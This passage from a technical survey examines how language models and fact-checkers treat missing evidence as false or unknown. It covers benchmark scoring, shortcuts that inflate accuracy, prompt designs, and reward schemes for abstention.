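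The best score on these tasks was 46.9%, shared by Grok Deep Research and a version of Qwen3 that the researchers classed as a reasoning model rather than a search system. Qwen's own deep-research product scored 4.1%. Being able to search evidently doesn't guarantee that a system will reject a false premise. All 16 systems scored zero on the task with the missing figures, although reading a complete report is enough to establish that a figure isn't in it.

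These tasks penalise systems for inventing a report but not for denying a real one, so a system that replied "no such report exists" to every request would pass the Goldman Sachs question. Liu and colleagues describe the ideal response as deducing that the report does not exist after a broad search finds nothing. "I found no evidence of this report" would be safer, unless the system had checked a complete list of the bank's publications. Measuring false denials would require mixing invented reports with real but obscure ones, as GroundEval does with events inside a company.

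### Looking inside the cabinet

An agent can justifiably conclude that something is absent if its environment guarantees a complete answer. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents GAVA, an agent built for a text-based simulation of household tasks. A person tells GAVA where an object is, but may be mistaken. GAVA concludes that the object is "not here" only if it has inspected the place and received a complete list of the visible contents that does not include the object.

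In one task, GAVA needs a saltshaker, and the person says that it is in cabinet 2:

1. GAVA has no evidence for or against this, so it treats the claim as unknown.
2. It compares its options. Accepting or rejecting the claim immediately has an expected cost of 0.5, asking the person costs 0.25 and checking costs 0.10, so it checks.
3. It reaches the cabinet and finds it closed. This is not evidence about the contents.
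4. It opens the cabinet and receives the full list, a glass bottle and a plate.
5. It rejects the claim that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2, but draws no conclusion about the other cabinets.

The closed cabinet is like the document library that the agent never opened, and the full list is like the directory listing that let the 1994 Unix agent conclude that a file was missing.

GAVA correctly judged all 972 true and false claims in the basic test. When Cheng and colleagues removed its ability to draw negative conclusions from a complete list, it still accepted the true claims after checking but could not reject any false ones, which left half of the claims unresolved. This under-closure would not show up in a measure that counted only wrong decisions, because every decision GAVA made was correct.

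GAVA follows hand-written rules, so its results don't show that a language model would reason this way. It also relies on the simulation to list everything in an open cabinet. A real robot's camera could miss a saltshaker behind a plate, and most search tools don't report how much they left out.

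## How should open-world reasoning be tested?

A test of how models treat missing facts has to detect both over-closure and under-closure. Accuracy alone can fail to reveal either error, because a model can apply the wrong closure rule and still answer most questions correctly.

### How a fixed rule scores 70%

A program tested on ClosureBench could correctly work out what follows from each record but answer "unknown" whenever a statement is missing, regardless of the closure rule in the prompt.

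| Items | Number | Correct answers by the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 control scenarios, where the record proves or denies the statement | 384 | 384 |
| 192 other scenarios, open-world version | 192 | 192 |
| The same 192 scenarios, closed-world version | 192 | 0 |
| The same 192 scenarios, local version | 192 | 96 |
| Total | 960 | 672 (70%) |

The program's paired accuracy on the 192 scenarios is zero, because it gets every closed-world version wrong. Belardinelli and colleagues report the same overall and paired accuracy for a program that always interprets missing statements the same way. A program that treats every missing statement as false also scores 70% overall and zero on the pairs, since it gets every open-world version wrong.

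Including the control scenarios would hide the failure again, because they can be answered without any closure rule. Either program would then have a paired accuracy of 40% over all 320 scenarios. A program can look even better if it follows the open-world and closed-world rules but answers "unknown" to every missing statement under the local rule. It would score 90% overall and 50% on the 192 scenarios.

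Scoring should also account for how often each answer is correct. In the real documents that Min and colleagues used, "unknown" is correct twice as often as "no", so a model that always answered "unknown" would be right 67% of the time. They calculate accuracy separately for each correct answer and average the two, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

A stronger test uses matched versions of an item, in which the question and the facts stay the same but a change in the coverage or the closure rule changes the correct answer. A model that ignores this change will give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong, whether it always gives a fixed answer, guesses from the question's wording or relies on facts remembered from training.

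Paired accuracy doesn't show whether a model's errors are over-closure or under-closure, so a test should report both rates beside it. Paired accuracy also falls as the number of versions grows. If a model makes independent mistakes on 10% of items, it will get 81% of pairs right but only 73% of sets of three.

A model may also find a shortcut in the description of the source, such as answering "no" whenever it sees the word "complete". The scope mismatches in CROWN-QA detect this shortcut. Min and colleagues rejected any mismatch that a model could spot from an obvious difference in wording, such as different years in the question and the source.

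### Labels for missing evidence

Benchmarks had labels for missing evidence well before anyone varied coverage in this way. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released in 2018, includes more than 50,000 questions with no answer in the accompanying Wikipedia passage. Crowd workers wrote them to resemble answerable questions, and a model should abstain from answering them.

FEVER, from the same year, consists of claims to check against Wikipedia and label as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". SciFact extended this approach in 2020 to scientific claims written by experts, with research abstracts as the evidence. AVeriTeC later applied it to real claims, with evidence from the web, and added a label for conflicting evidence.

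These benchmarks test whether a model can tell if the evidence settles a question. They don't hold the facts fixed while changing what the source covers, so they can't show whether a model can recognize when missing information justifies answering "no". A model that learned to answer "not enough information" whenever a passage doesn't mention something could do well on all of them, then give the same answer about a paper missing from a complete conference index, where the correct answer is "no".

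Some benchmark labels also contain a hidden closed-world assumption. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film. The evidence calls it a science-fiction film, and the benchmark's label is "refuted". The tested model answered "not enough information". The label is justified only if the evidence lists all of the film's genres, because a film can be both science fiction and horror. The benchmark counts the model's answer as an error, but that answer seems at least as reasonable as the label.

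### Learning to recognise an empty page

Benchmark makers also have to decide what evidence to attach to a claim that the evidence should not settle. They can leave the evidence field empty, attach an unrelated passage, or find a passage on the right subject that lacks the decisive fact. All three can be labeled "not enough information", but a model learns different things from each.

In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) measured the difference with a method called NEI-CAP. They made five versions of SciFact that differed only in the evidence attached to the "not enough information" claims. They trained a verifier (a small language model that assigns one of the three labels) on each version and tested each verifier on all five.

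A verifier trained on empty placeholders had an F1 score of 100 for "not enough information" when the test also used placeholders. On passages related to the claim but insufficient, its score was zero. Qiu and colleagues repeated this with three small models and five training runs each, and none of the 15 verifiers predicted "not enough information" on the related passages.

Two people reviewed 250 of the related passages to check whether any settled the claim, and found that about 11% did. From the rest, Qiu and colleagues selected 54 difficult cases whose claims had not appeared in training. The correct label for all 54 is "not enough information", and the next table shows the main verifier's answers after each type of training.

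| Insufficient evidence used in training | "Not enough information" (correct) | "Supported" | "Refuted" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty placeholder | 0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Sentences from predictable positions in a document | 0% | 90.7% | 9.3% |
| Unrelated passages | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
| Related passages found by keyword search | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Indecisive passages from documents cited for the claim | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

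Mixing the types helped if the mixture included difficult ones. Recall was 17.8% after training on the three easy types together, 77.0% after training on the two difficult types, and 91.5% after training on all five.

After easy training, most of the verifier's errors were wrong "supported" labels. It apparently treated passages on the same subject as confirming the claim, which is a different mistake from treating silence as denial. NEI-CAP is therefore more useful as a warning about test design than as a measure of over-closure. The same warning applies to closure tests, because if every partial source in a training set contains "some of", a model can learn the phrase without learning anything about coverage.

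Qwen2.5-7B, a larger, general-purpose model that generates text, was vulnerable too. It recognised 96.3% of the 54 cases before any extra training. After Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further on a particular task) on placeholders alone, it recognised 1.1% of the cases, although it still had a perfect score on placeholders. After fine-tuning on all five types, it recognised 85.6% of the cases.

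The original 96.3% was partly due to the model overusing the "not enough information" label. On the full test, it chose that label 45.3% of the time, although the label was correct for 34.5% of the claims. After fine-tuning on all five types, it used the label 34.3% of the time and became much better at identifying refuted claims. Recall on insufficient evidence can therefore fall while the model improves.

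A paired test can show when a verifier overuses the "insufficient evidence" label. Qiu and colleagues gave verifiers 114 claims twice, once with decisive evidence and once with insufficient evidence. One verifier, based on SciBERT, recognised the insufficient evidence every time but labelled only 0.6% of the claims correctly when the evidence was decisive. It therefore got both versions right only 0.6% of the time.

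The gap between 0% and 91.5% is too large to be chance, but the 54 cases are too few to detect small differences. Most of the verifiers were small models that only assign labels, so the results don't show how a current frontier model would respond to the same training.

### Fact-checking with all of Wikipedia

Complete fact-checking systems show a similar weakness. Pavlíček and colleagues tested one built on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, using 193 claims from FEVER and its successor, FEVER 2.0. In one condition, the system searched a small store containing only the sentences annotators had marked as evidence. In the other, it searched a copy of Wikipedia with 5.4 million pages.

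| Claims | Correct with the small store | Correct with all of Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER, "not enough information" | 24 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| FEVER 2.0, "not enough information" | 25 of 31 | 8 of 31 |
| Both, "supported" or "refuted" | 101 of 128 | 101 of 128 |

Searching all of Wikipedia instead of the small store did not change overall accuracy on claims with decisive evidence, but it nearly eliminated correct answers of "not enough information". The small store had made those answers easy because it contained nothing on the subject for 39 of the 65 claims where that was the correct answer. The system got 38 of those 39 right. For the other 26, the store held sentences about a related claim, and the system got only 11 right. With all of Wikipedia, related pages were available for every claim, and almost all of the errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted".

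Some of those verdicts may be correct. A label of "not enough information" means that annotators looked for evidence and didn't find it, and a system that searches millions of pages may find something they missed. This probably can't explain a fall from 49 correct answers to 14, but the labels are less certain when the system can search more than the annotators did.

Fact-checkers also make the opposite mistake. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical evidence to ten open-weight models and looked at 215 claims whose correct label was "supported" or "refuted". The models' final verdict was "not enough information" for 8% to 38% of these claims, and larger models were not consistently better.

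Software around the model caused some of these errors. In the main experiment, 33 claims ended as "not enough information" although the model had received all the evidence that annotators considered decisive. The model gave that answer for 15 of them. For the other 18, it gave a different verdict and a checking rule replaced it. One rule flagged claims about what somebody had said, so that a second check could confirm the quotation. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered this rule because it treated "states" as a verb. The system then withdrew a correct verdict, and anyone who saw only the final answer might have thought the model was being cautious.

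*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that checks spoken claims about traffic law and answers "not covered" if the rules it finds don't settle the claim. In a test of 141 claims, it correctly gave that answer to all 16 claims that the law didn't settle. But it also gave it to 23 claims that the law did settle, so only 16 of its 39 "not covered" verdicts were correct.

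AVeriTeC's real-world claims appear to be harder still. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2025) reports that the best of seven entries scored 33.17%. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no entry scored above 0.1 out of 1 on the claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. The entries ran in under a minute per claim on specified hardware, so their scores don't show the best that current models can do.

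### Graders can make the same mistake

Many tests use a second language model to grade free-text answers, and the grader may treat a claim as false just because the source doesn't mention it. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had to guard against this in *LLMpedia*, where they asked language models to write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Their grader, GPT-4.1 nano, compared claims from a sample of the articles with Wikipedia and other websites, and labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient".

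The judge's instructions require the label "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't mention something. In one example, the claim is that a school was founded in 1920. Evidence that the school was founded in 1850 refutes the claim, but evidence that it is in Paris and offers art programs is insufficient.

The rule was not quite enough, so Saeed and Razniewski also had software search the judge's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and change "refuted" to "insufficient" where it found them. This changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. A person who checked samples of the judge's verdicts agreed least often with "refuted", at 82% with evidence from Wikipedia and 70% with evidence from other websites. The 70% figure comes from only ten verdicts.

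A mistake of this kind could change the main finding. For articles by GPT-5 mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. If the judge had counted every insufficient claim as refuted, the model would have appeared wrong in nearly a third of its claims.

The rule suits Wikipedia, which leaves out a great deal, but it would cause under-closure with a complete source. Suppose a funding body publishes a full list of excluded applicants, and a judge correctly rejects the claim that a company is excluded. If the judge's explanation is that the list "does not mention" the company, the software would change the correct verdict to "insufficient".

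A grader for closure tests needs information about what the source covers. ClosureBench and CROWN-QA avoid this requirement by having models choose from a short list of labels. This is more reliable than using a judge, but it can't show whether a model would write "I found no such paper" or "no such paper exists" in its own words.

### One test item in five versions

The funding body's list can serve as a worked example. The question is whether the body has excluded Northfield Labs, a fictional company, from its 2026 grant round. In the first four versions, the source lists the same three excluded applicants, Alder Systems, Birch Robotics and Corwen Bio, and only the sentence that introduces them changes.

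| Version | Introduction to the names | Correct answer | Error it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | "This is the complete list of applicants excluded from the 2026 round." | "no" | Under-closure |
| Partial | "These are some of the applicants excluded from the 2026 round." | "unknown" | Over-closure despite an explicit warning |
| Wrong scope | "This is the complete list of applicants excluded from the 2026 round for applying late." | "unknown" | Over-closure in response to the word "complete" |
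| Implied | "A press briefing on exclusions from the 2026 round named these applicants." | "unknown" | Over-closure from missing what the type of source implies |
| Positive support | As in the partial version, but with Northfield Labs in place of Corwen Bio | "yes" | Assuming that the name is absent |

CROWN-QA leaves out positive support, so a model never has to look for the fact. The fifth version removes this shortcut. It uses a partial list because one positive example establishes a "yes" even when the source is incomplete.

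A model gets credit for the item only if it answers all five versions correctly. The next table shows how several shortcuts would do.

| Shortcut | Versions correct | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer "unknown" | 3 of 5 | Complete, positive support |
| "Yes" if the name is listed, otherwise "no" | 2 of 5 | Partial, wrong scope, implied |
| "Yes" if the name is listed, otherwise "unknown" | 4 of 5 | Complete |
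| "Yes" if the name is listed, "no" if the text says "complete", otherwise "unknown" | 4 of 5 | Wrong scope |
| Judge the coverage correctly but never look for the name | 4 of 5 | Positive support |

Three of these shortcuts would score 80% on ordinary accuracy, and none would get credit for the item.

A model could still pass by answering "yes" if the name is listed, "no" if it is missing from a list that the text explicitly calls complete for the whole round, and "unknown" otherwise. It would get the press briefing right without understanding press briefings. A sixth version could take the names from "the funding body's official register of exclusions from the 2026 round". The correct answer would be "no", but a model using this shortcut would answer "unknown" because the text never says that the register is complete.

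The implied versions depend on how people understand words such as "register" and "briefing", so a test's designers should first ask several readers for their answers and drop any wording on which the readers disagree. The other versions need this less because their text states the coverage.

A full test would need many items like this one, with different subjects, names and wordings, and with the listed name in different positions. If developers split the items between training and testing, they should keep all versions of an item in the same set, as in NEI-CAP. Otherwise a model could see four versions in training and recognise the fifth in the test.

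Tests should also run each item more than once. Pavlíček and colleagues sent the same 293 requests to one model twice, with settings meant to make its replies repeatable, and 20 of the verdicts changed. Overall accuracy hardly moved because the changes nearly cancelled out, but they would not do so in a paired score, where one changed answer is enough to lose the whole item.

Running each item with and without a stated closure rule would help locate the cause of a failure. For the press briefing, the added rule could say that the list may be incomplete, so a missing name should be treated as unknown. A model that succeeds only with this rule can apply it but can't infer from the briefing that the list may be incomplete. If the model fails both times, it has trouble applying the rule, and a clearer description of the source is unlikely to be enough.

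## Can prompting, training or system design correct the errors?

Stating the closure rule in the prompt should help a model whose only problem is that it doesn't know the rule. Min and colleagues tested this on CROWN-QA's artificial pairs. They compared the basic prompt, which gives no rule, with six others:

- **Rule:** answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question, and otherwise "unknown".
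- **Rule and reasoning:** the same rule, with a request to reason step by step.
- **Rule and caution:** the same rule, with an instruction to answer "unknown" when in doubt about coverage.
- **Rule and self-check:** the same rule, followed by a second call in which the model reviews its first answer.
- **Certificate:** describe what the question and the evidence cover, then judge whether the evidence is complete for the question.
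- **Certificate and reasoning:** the certificate, with step-by-step reasoning first.

In the next table, each cell gives over-closure first and under-closure second.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| Rule | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule and reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
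| Rule and caution | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule and self-check | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |
| Certificate | 20.4% / 14.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% | 55.6% / 1.9% |
| Certificate and reasoning | 24.6% / 4.0% | 17.6% / 6.6% | 40.3% / 1.6% |

Paired accuracy shows whether a prompt made a model better at telling the two sources apart or only changed which answer it preferred.

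| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 42.8% | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| Rule | 60.0% | 67.1% | 50.5% |
| Rule and reasoning | 68.1% | 79.8% | 70.9% |
| Rule and caution | 56.6% | 66.2% | 62.3% |
| Rule and self-check | 49.4% | 70.4% | 46.6% |
| Certificate | 66.1% | 75.8% | 42.6% |
| Certificate and reasoning | 71.9% | 75.9% | 58.3% |

Self-checking cut Qwen's over-closure from 37.2% with the basic prompt to 8.8%, but raised its under-closure from 21.6% to 42.3%. Part of the fall in over-closure came from the rule, which the self-check prompt includes. Compared with the rule alone, self-checking lowered Qwen's paired accuracy by about 11 points, because it made Qwen less likely to answer "no" even when the source was complete. Haiku and Gemma instead answered "no" more often after reviewing their answers.

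The instruction to be cautious had a more predictable effect, moving all three models toward "unknown". This helped Gemma, whose errors were mostly unjustified "no" answers, but hurt Qwen. A developer would therefore need to know which error a model tends to make before choosing such a prompt.

Stating the rule and asking for reasoning raised paired accuracy by 25 to 48 points over the basic prompt. For pairs with a partial source, however, accuracy still depended heavily on how the text indicated what it covered.

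| Coverage, with rule and reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit | 94.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Paraphrased | 97.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Implied | 8.7% | 15.1% | 6.4% |
| Misleading | 33.3% | 75.6% | 61.5% |

No model exceeded 17.6% accuracy on the implied pairs with any of the seven prompts. The rule covers what to do with a partial list, but a model still has to infer that a highlights digest is one. Adding self-checking to the rule raised the share of implicitly partial sources for which Qwen answered "unknown" from 19.9% to 57.7%. But Qwen also answered "unknown" for 46% of the implicitly complete sources, and its paired accuracy was only 14.4%.

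### The certificate prompt

The certificate is the three-field form that Min and colleagues also used to trace where errors began. For the reader with 20 search results, a correct certificate would look like this:

1. **Query scope:** titles of all MLConf 2024 papers, in every track.
2. **Evidence coverage:** the top 20 results of a keyword search, which are partial.
3. **Complete for the query:** false.

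Software then turns "false" into "unknown" and "true" into "no". This raised paired accuracy for Qwen and Haiku compared with the rule alone, but lowered it for Gemma, which usually made its errors in the second field. A certificate still gives a person something to check, because a wrong description of the source is easier to spot than a wrong "no".

On partial sources with misleading wording, adding reasoning to the certificate lowered accuracy by about 30 points for Qwen and 37 for Haiku, but raised it by 20 for Gemma.

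The prompts also had uneven effects in tests with real conference proceedings. The next table shows how often each model was right about a list of all the titles from two collections, all the titles from only one of them, and some of the titles from both.

| Model | Prompt | Full list | One collection | Incomplete selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Rule | 0% | 100% | 100% |
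| Qwen3.5-9B | Rule and reasoning | 88.7% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Certificate | 93.2% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rule | 99.2% | 32.7% | 3.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rule and reasoning | 100% | 98.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Certificate | 95.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Rule | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Rule and reasoning | 100% | 93.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Certificate | 100% | 98.9% | 1.9% |

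Given only the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" to everything and Gemma answered "no" to almost everything. Adding reasoning or a certificate largely fixed the mistake about scope. The incomplete selections remained hard for Haiku and Gemma, but Qwen did well on them with a certificate. Drug labels were much easier. With the rule and reasoning, every model was right about at least 85% of each type of extract, including the Highlights, which carry a statement that they are incomplete.

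### Prompts that correct only one error

Some prompts improve scores on a test by assuming its closure rule. The prompt-writing method of Singh and colleagues raised DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on FOLIO from 75.6% to 82.5%, and GPT-4.1-mini's by a similar amount. The advice it produced for GPT-4.1-mini includes "Do NOT treat the absence of evidence as evidence of falsity." This works for FOLIO, where the open-world assumption always applies. But a model that followed it when given a complete conference index would answer "unknown" where the correct answer was "no".

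Huang and colleagues tried to correct the opposite error in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often answered "unknown" on FOLIO when the statement was provably true or false. Their method relies on the fact that a statement is true exactly when its denial is false:

1. Ask whether the statement is true, false or unknown, and ask the same about its denial.
2. If one is true and the other false, accept the result.
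3. If either answer is "unknown", ask that question again. If only one answer is still "unknown", infer it from the other.
4. If both are still "unknown", ask whether the premises prove the statement, and whether they prove the denial. Accept a definite answer only if exactly one reply is "yes".

If the model judges both true or both false, a further call decides between them. The method needed four to five calls per question on average. It cut GPT-5.2's unjustified "unknown" answers from 41.5% to 36.3% of the provable cases, and Claude's from 72.6% to 53.3%. Of the 69 statements that really were unknown, GPT-5.2 still got eight wrong, while Claude's errors rose from 13 to 21.

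This check can't detect over-closure, because the unjustified answers are consistent with each other. A model that mistakes a digest for a complete record will say that no matching paper exists, and will also say that the statement "no matching paper exists" is true.

### Training on certified solutions

Bao and colleagues tried to teach models a closure rule, the well-founded semantics, by fine-tuning them on step-by-step solutions that a solver had certified. On 44 new problems, the accuracy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, rose from 41% to 91%, then to 93% after further training on preferred and rejected answers. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 59% to an average of 93% over three training runs.

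The training problems, like those 44, had story-like wording. When Bao and colleagues put the same 44 problems in NAF-Bench's abstract "proposition x" wording, the fine-tuned Gemma got 28 right, compared with 30 before training. The drop of two is too small to matter, but the earlier gain did not appear. The original model had already done better on the abstract wording than on the stories, where it got 18 right. Much of what the model learned in training may therefore have been how to read one kind of story.

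Bao and colleagues recommend training on several wordings. The NEI-CAP experiments also suggest that training data should be varied, since verifiers trained only on empty placeholders failed on real passages. To teach a model when to treat a source as complete, the training set would also need many types of sources, because a solver can verify reasoning about a program but can't verify that a digest is incomplete.

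### Rewards for "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked solutions. The model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. If the grader gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong guess, so guessing never scores lower than "I don't know" and sometimes scores higher.

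*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gave "I don't know" a score of 0. The next table shows average results on four question-answering benchmarks for models given retrieved documents. The last column is the share left after subtracting correct and wrong answers from the total.

| Model | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
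| Llama 3.1 8B | +1 or −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1, 0 or −1 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No further training | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1 or −1 | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1, 0 or −1 | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The zero reduced wrong answers far more than correct ones, but the models gave up some questions they would otherwise have got right.

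How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a correct "no" earns +1, "unknown" earns 0 and a wrong "no" costs k. If "no" is correct with probability p, its expected reward is

p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). The threshold is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.75 for k = 3 and 0.9 for k = 9. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, derive the threshold of 0.5 for TruthRL's reward. They also describe a method in which the user chooses a risk score t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns +1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns 2t − 1, so the model gains by answering only if its probability of being right is above t.

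Another method, *TIAR*, adjusts the reward for abstaining by 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the model's attempted answers to that question that were correct. The adjustment ranges from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. An attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, so the break-even point is still p = 0.5, but the incentive is stronger on very easy and very hard questions. *TIAR* beat the fixed reward of zero on 17 of 31 test sets in a single training run, which is close to what chance would produce.

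*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for refusing that is larger on questions they usually get wrong. The training lowers this reward when an agent refuses too often and raises it when the agent refuses too rarely. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a fixed positive reward for abstaining, and the size of the reward controls how often the model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

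Too much abstention can be hard to undo. If every answer in a group is "I don't know", they all get the same score, so the scores provide no basis for favouring an alternative. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a fix for a collapse in this kind of training.

### When "unknown" is the right answer

A score of zero is reasonable when the model abstains, because it has not answered, but less so when a model reading the top 20 search results answers "unknown" and that is the correct answer. The resulting error depends on what the grader compares the answer with.

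Suppose the grader checks whether the paper exists. With the earlier figures of 90% corpus coverage and 80% retriever recall, and a starting probability of 0.5 that the paper exists, "no" is correct with probability 0.78 when the search finds no mention of it. With k = 3, answering "no" scores 0.78 − 3 × 0.22 = 0.12 on average, while "unknown" scores zero, so training encourages over-closure. A larger k would stop this guess, but not a guess about something less likely to exist in the first place.

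If the grader instead checks whether the source justifies the answer, giving "unknown" a flat zero can encourage under-closure. Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to a list being complete. Answering "no" then earns 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 on average, so the model scores better with "unknown", even though that answer is probably wrong by its own estimate. Scoring "unknown" as right or wrong, like any other answer, removes this incentive.

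| Source | "No" | "Unknown" with a flat zero | "Unknown" scored as an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete index | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Top 20 search results | −3 | 0 | +1 |

Under the scoring in the last column, "unknown" has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 in the same situation, so "no" is the better choice. More generally, if an unjustified "no" loses k points and an unjustified "unknown" loses m, "no" has the higher expected score when the probability that the source is complete for the question exceeds (1 + k)/(2 + k + m). This threshold is about 0.67 here, and a developer can raise it where over-closure is more dangerous. Abstention can still score zero if the model has a separate way to say that it couldn't judge the source.

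Wei and colleagues describe a variant that gives +1 for "I don't know" when none of 256 sampled answers was correct. This measures whether the model can produce a correct answer, not whether a source covers the question. A model could correctly answer every time that a particular paper does not exist and still have no basis for that claim in a digest.

### Rewarding whole pairs

A model can also earn reward by giving the same answer to every question. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that always answers "unknown" gets half the maximum reward on CROWN-QA's artificial pairs and two-thirds on its real documents. Penalties can remove this advantage for one mixture of questions, but the advantage returns if the mixture changes.

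The following proposal is a derivation from the arithmetic, not a result from a training experiment. Give the model both versions of a pair separately, and reward it only if it answers "no" for the complete source and "unknown" for the partial one. If it answers "no" with probability a for the complete source and b for the partial one, its expected reward is

a(1 − b)

A model scores 0 if it always answers "no", which makes both probabilities 1, or always answers "unknown", which makes both 0. Choosing between the two answers by coin toss scores 0.25. A model can score higher only if it answers "no" more often for the complete source than for the partial one.

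However, a weak model would rarely earn a reward that requires both answers in a pair to be right. With the basic prompt, Gemma got 2.1% of the complete-versus-partial pairs right. If each attempt had that chance of success, about five in six groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them. Training could start with rewards for single answers and switch to pairs later. The training set would also need scope mismatches, since a model could otherwise earn the full reward by looking for the word "complete".

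### Letting a solver apply the rule

The model can instead translate the text into a logic program and leave the reasoning to a solver. Bao and colleagues tried this on 44 problems under the well-founded semantics. They also tried a prompt that made the model state the value of every proposition before answering. The table shows accuracy only for answers the scoring software could read.

| Model | Direct answer | States every value first | Translation and solver |
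| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59% | 82% | 95% |
| Llama3-8B | 49% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 62% | 69% | 89% |

If unreadable answers count as wrong, the solver's results fall to 70% for Llama3-8B and 77% for DeepSeek-R1, and Llama3-8B no longer gains from stating every value. The solver still gives the best result for each model.

The remaining errors came from translation. Llama3-8B produced 42 programs that the solver could read, but the scores imply that about 11 of them gave the wrong answer. These errors are harder to catch than a program that fails to run, because the solver returns a definite result even when the translation is wrong. The method is also less useful for models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which made no mistakes on the main test without a solver.

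Using a solver still requires judging a source's coverage. Suppose a model translates the titles in a highlights digest into facts. Under the well-founded semantics, any title not among them is false, so the result is over-closure. A program with explicit negation can avoid this by including a closed-world rule, like the earlier one for direct flights, only for complete sources. But if the model is used to choose whether to include that rule, it can wrongly treat the digest as complete during translation, just as it can when answering directly.

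### Contracts for missing evidence

The people who run a source are often better placed to make that decision. Song proposes that they record it, before an agent is deployed, in a contract that lists the evidence the agent needs. For each source, the team finds out how it records a true zero, an empty field, a missing row and a failed lookup, and which regions, periods and items it covers. The team then marks each piece of required evidence as ready, calculable with approval, unavailable or not yet verified. Any evidence not yet verified blocks the release.

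Song illustrates the benefit with a program that allocates electrical power between two data centres. One version replaces a missing record with zero, a common shortcut, while the other follows a contract that forbids this.

| Demand | Capacity of site A | Capacity of site B | With the shortcut | With the contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,300 kW | 1,000 kW | 500 kW | Meets the demand | Meets the demand |
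| 600 kW | No record | 400 kW | Reports a shortage of 200 kW | Reports insufficient evidence and names site A |
| 600 kW | Confirmed zero | 400 kW | Reports a shortage of 200 kW | Reports a shortage of 200 kW |

The shortage in the second row may not exist. The shortcut turned a missing record into a number, so a language model that received only the program's output could not detect this, however well it reasoned. Software has to preserve the difference between a missing record and a recorded number through to the user. Song warns that an interface can display a result of "insufficient evidence" as a green card marked "Confirmed".

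An agent could satisfy such a contract by withholding every conclusion, so Song also limits avoidable abstentions, where the agent had the evidence and authority to act. This would also catch under-closure. For safety rules, an agent must pass all of several repeated trials, which is much stricter than requiring a high average. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would pass all five independent trials only 77% of the time.

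The power example involves no language model, and Song reports no controlled test of the method with one. The method also takes considerable work, because each contract needs an owner, someone to keep it current and experts who know the data. That work may be worthwhile for a hospital's allergy records, but it isn't feasible for every page a web search might return.

### When nobody knows the coverage

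The reliability of a declaration of completeness depends on the person or program that makes it. If an organiser marks the conference index as complete and then accepts a late paper, the system will answer, wrongly and without hedging, that the paper does not exist. The declaration therefore needs a date and a precise scope, such as "all main-track and workshop titles as of 1 March".

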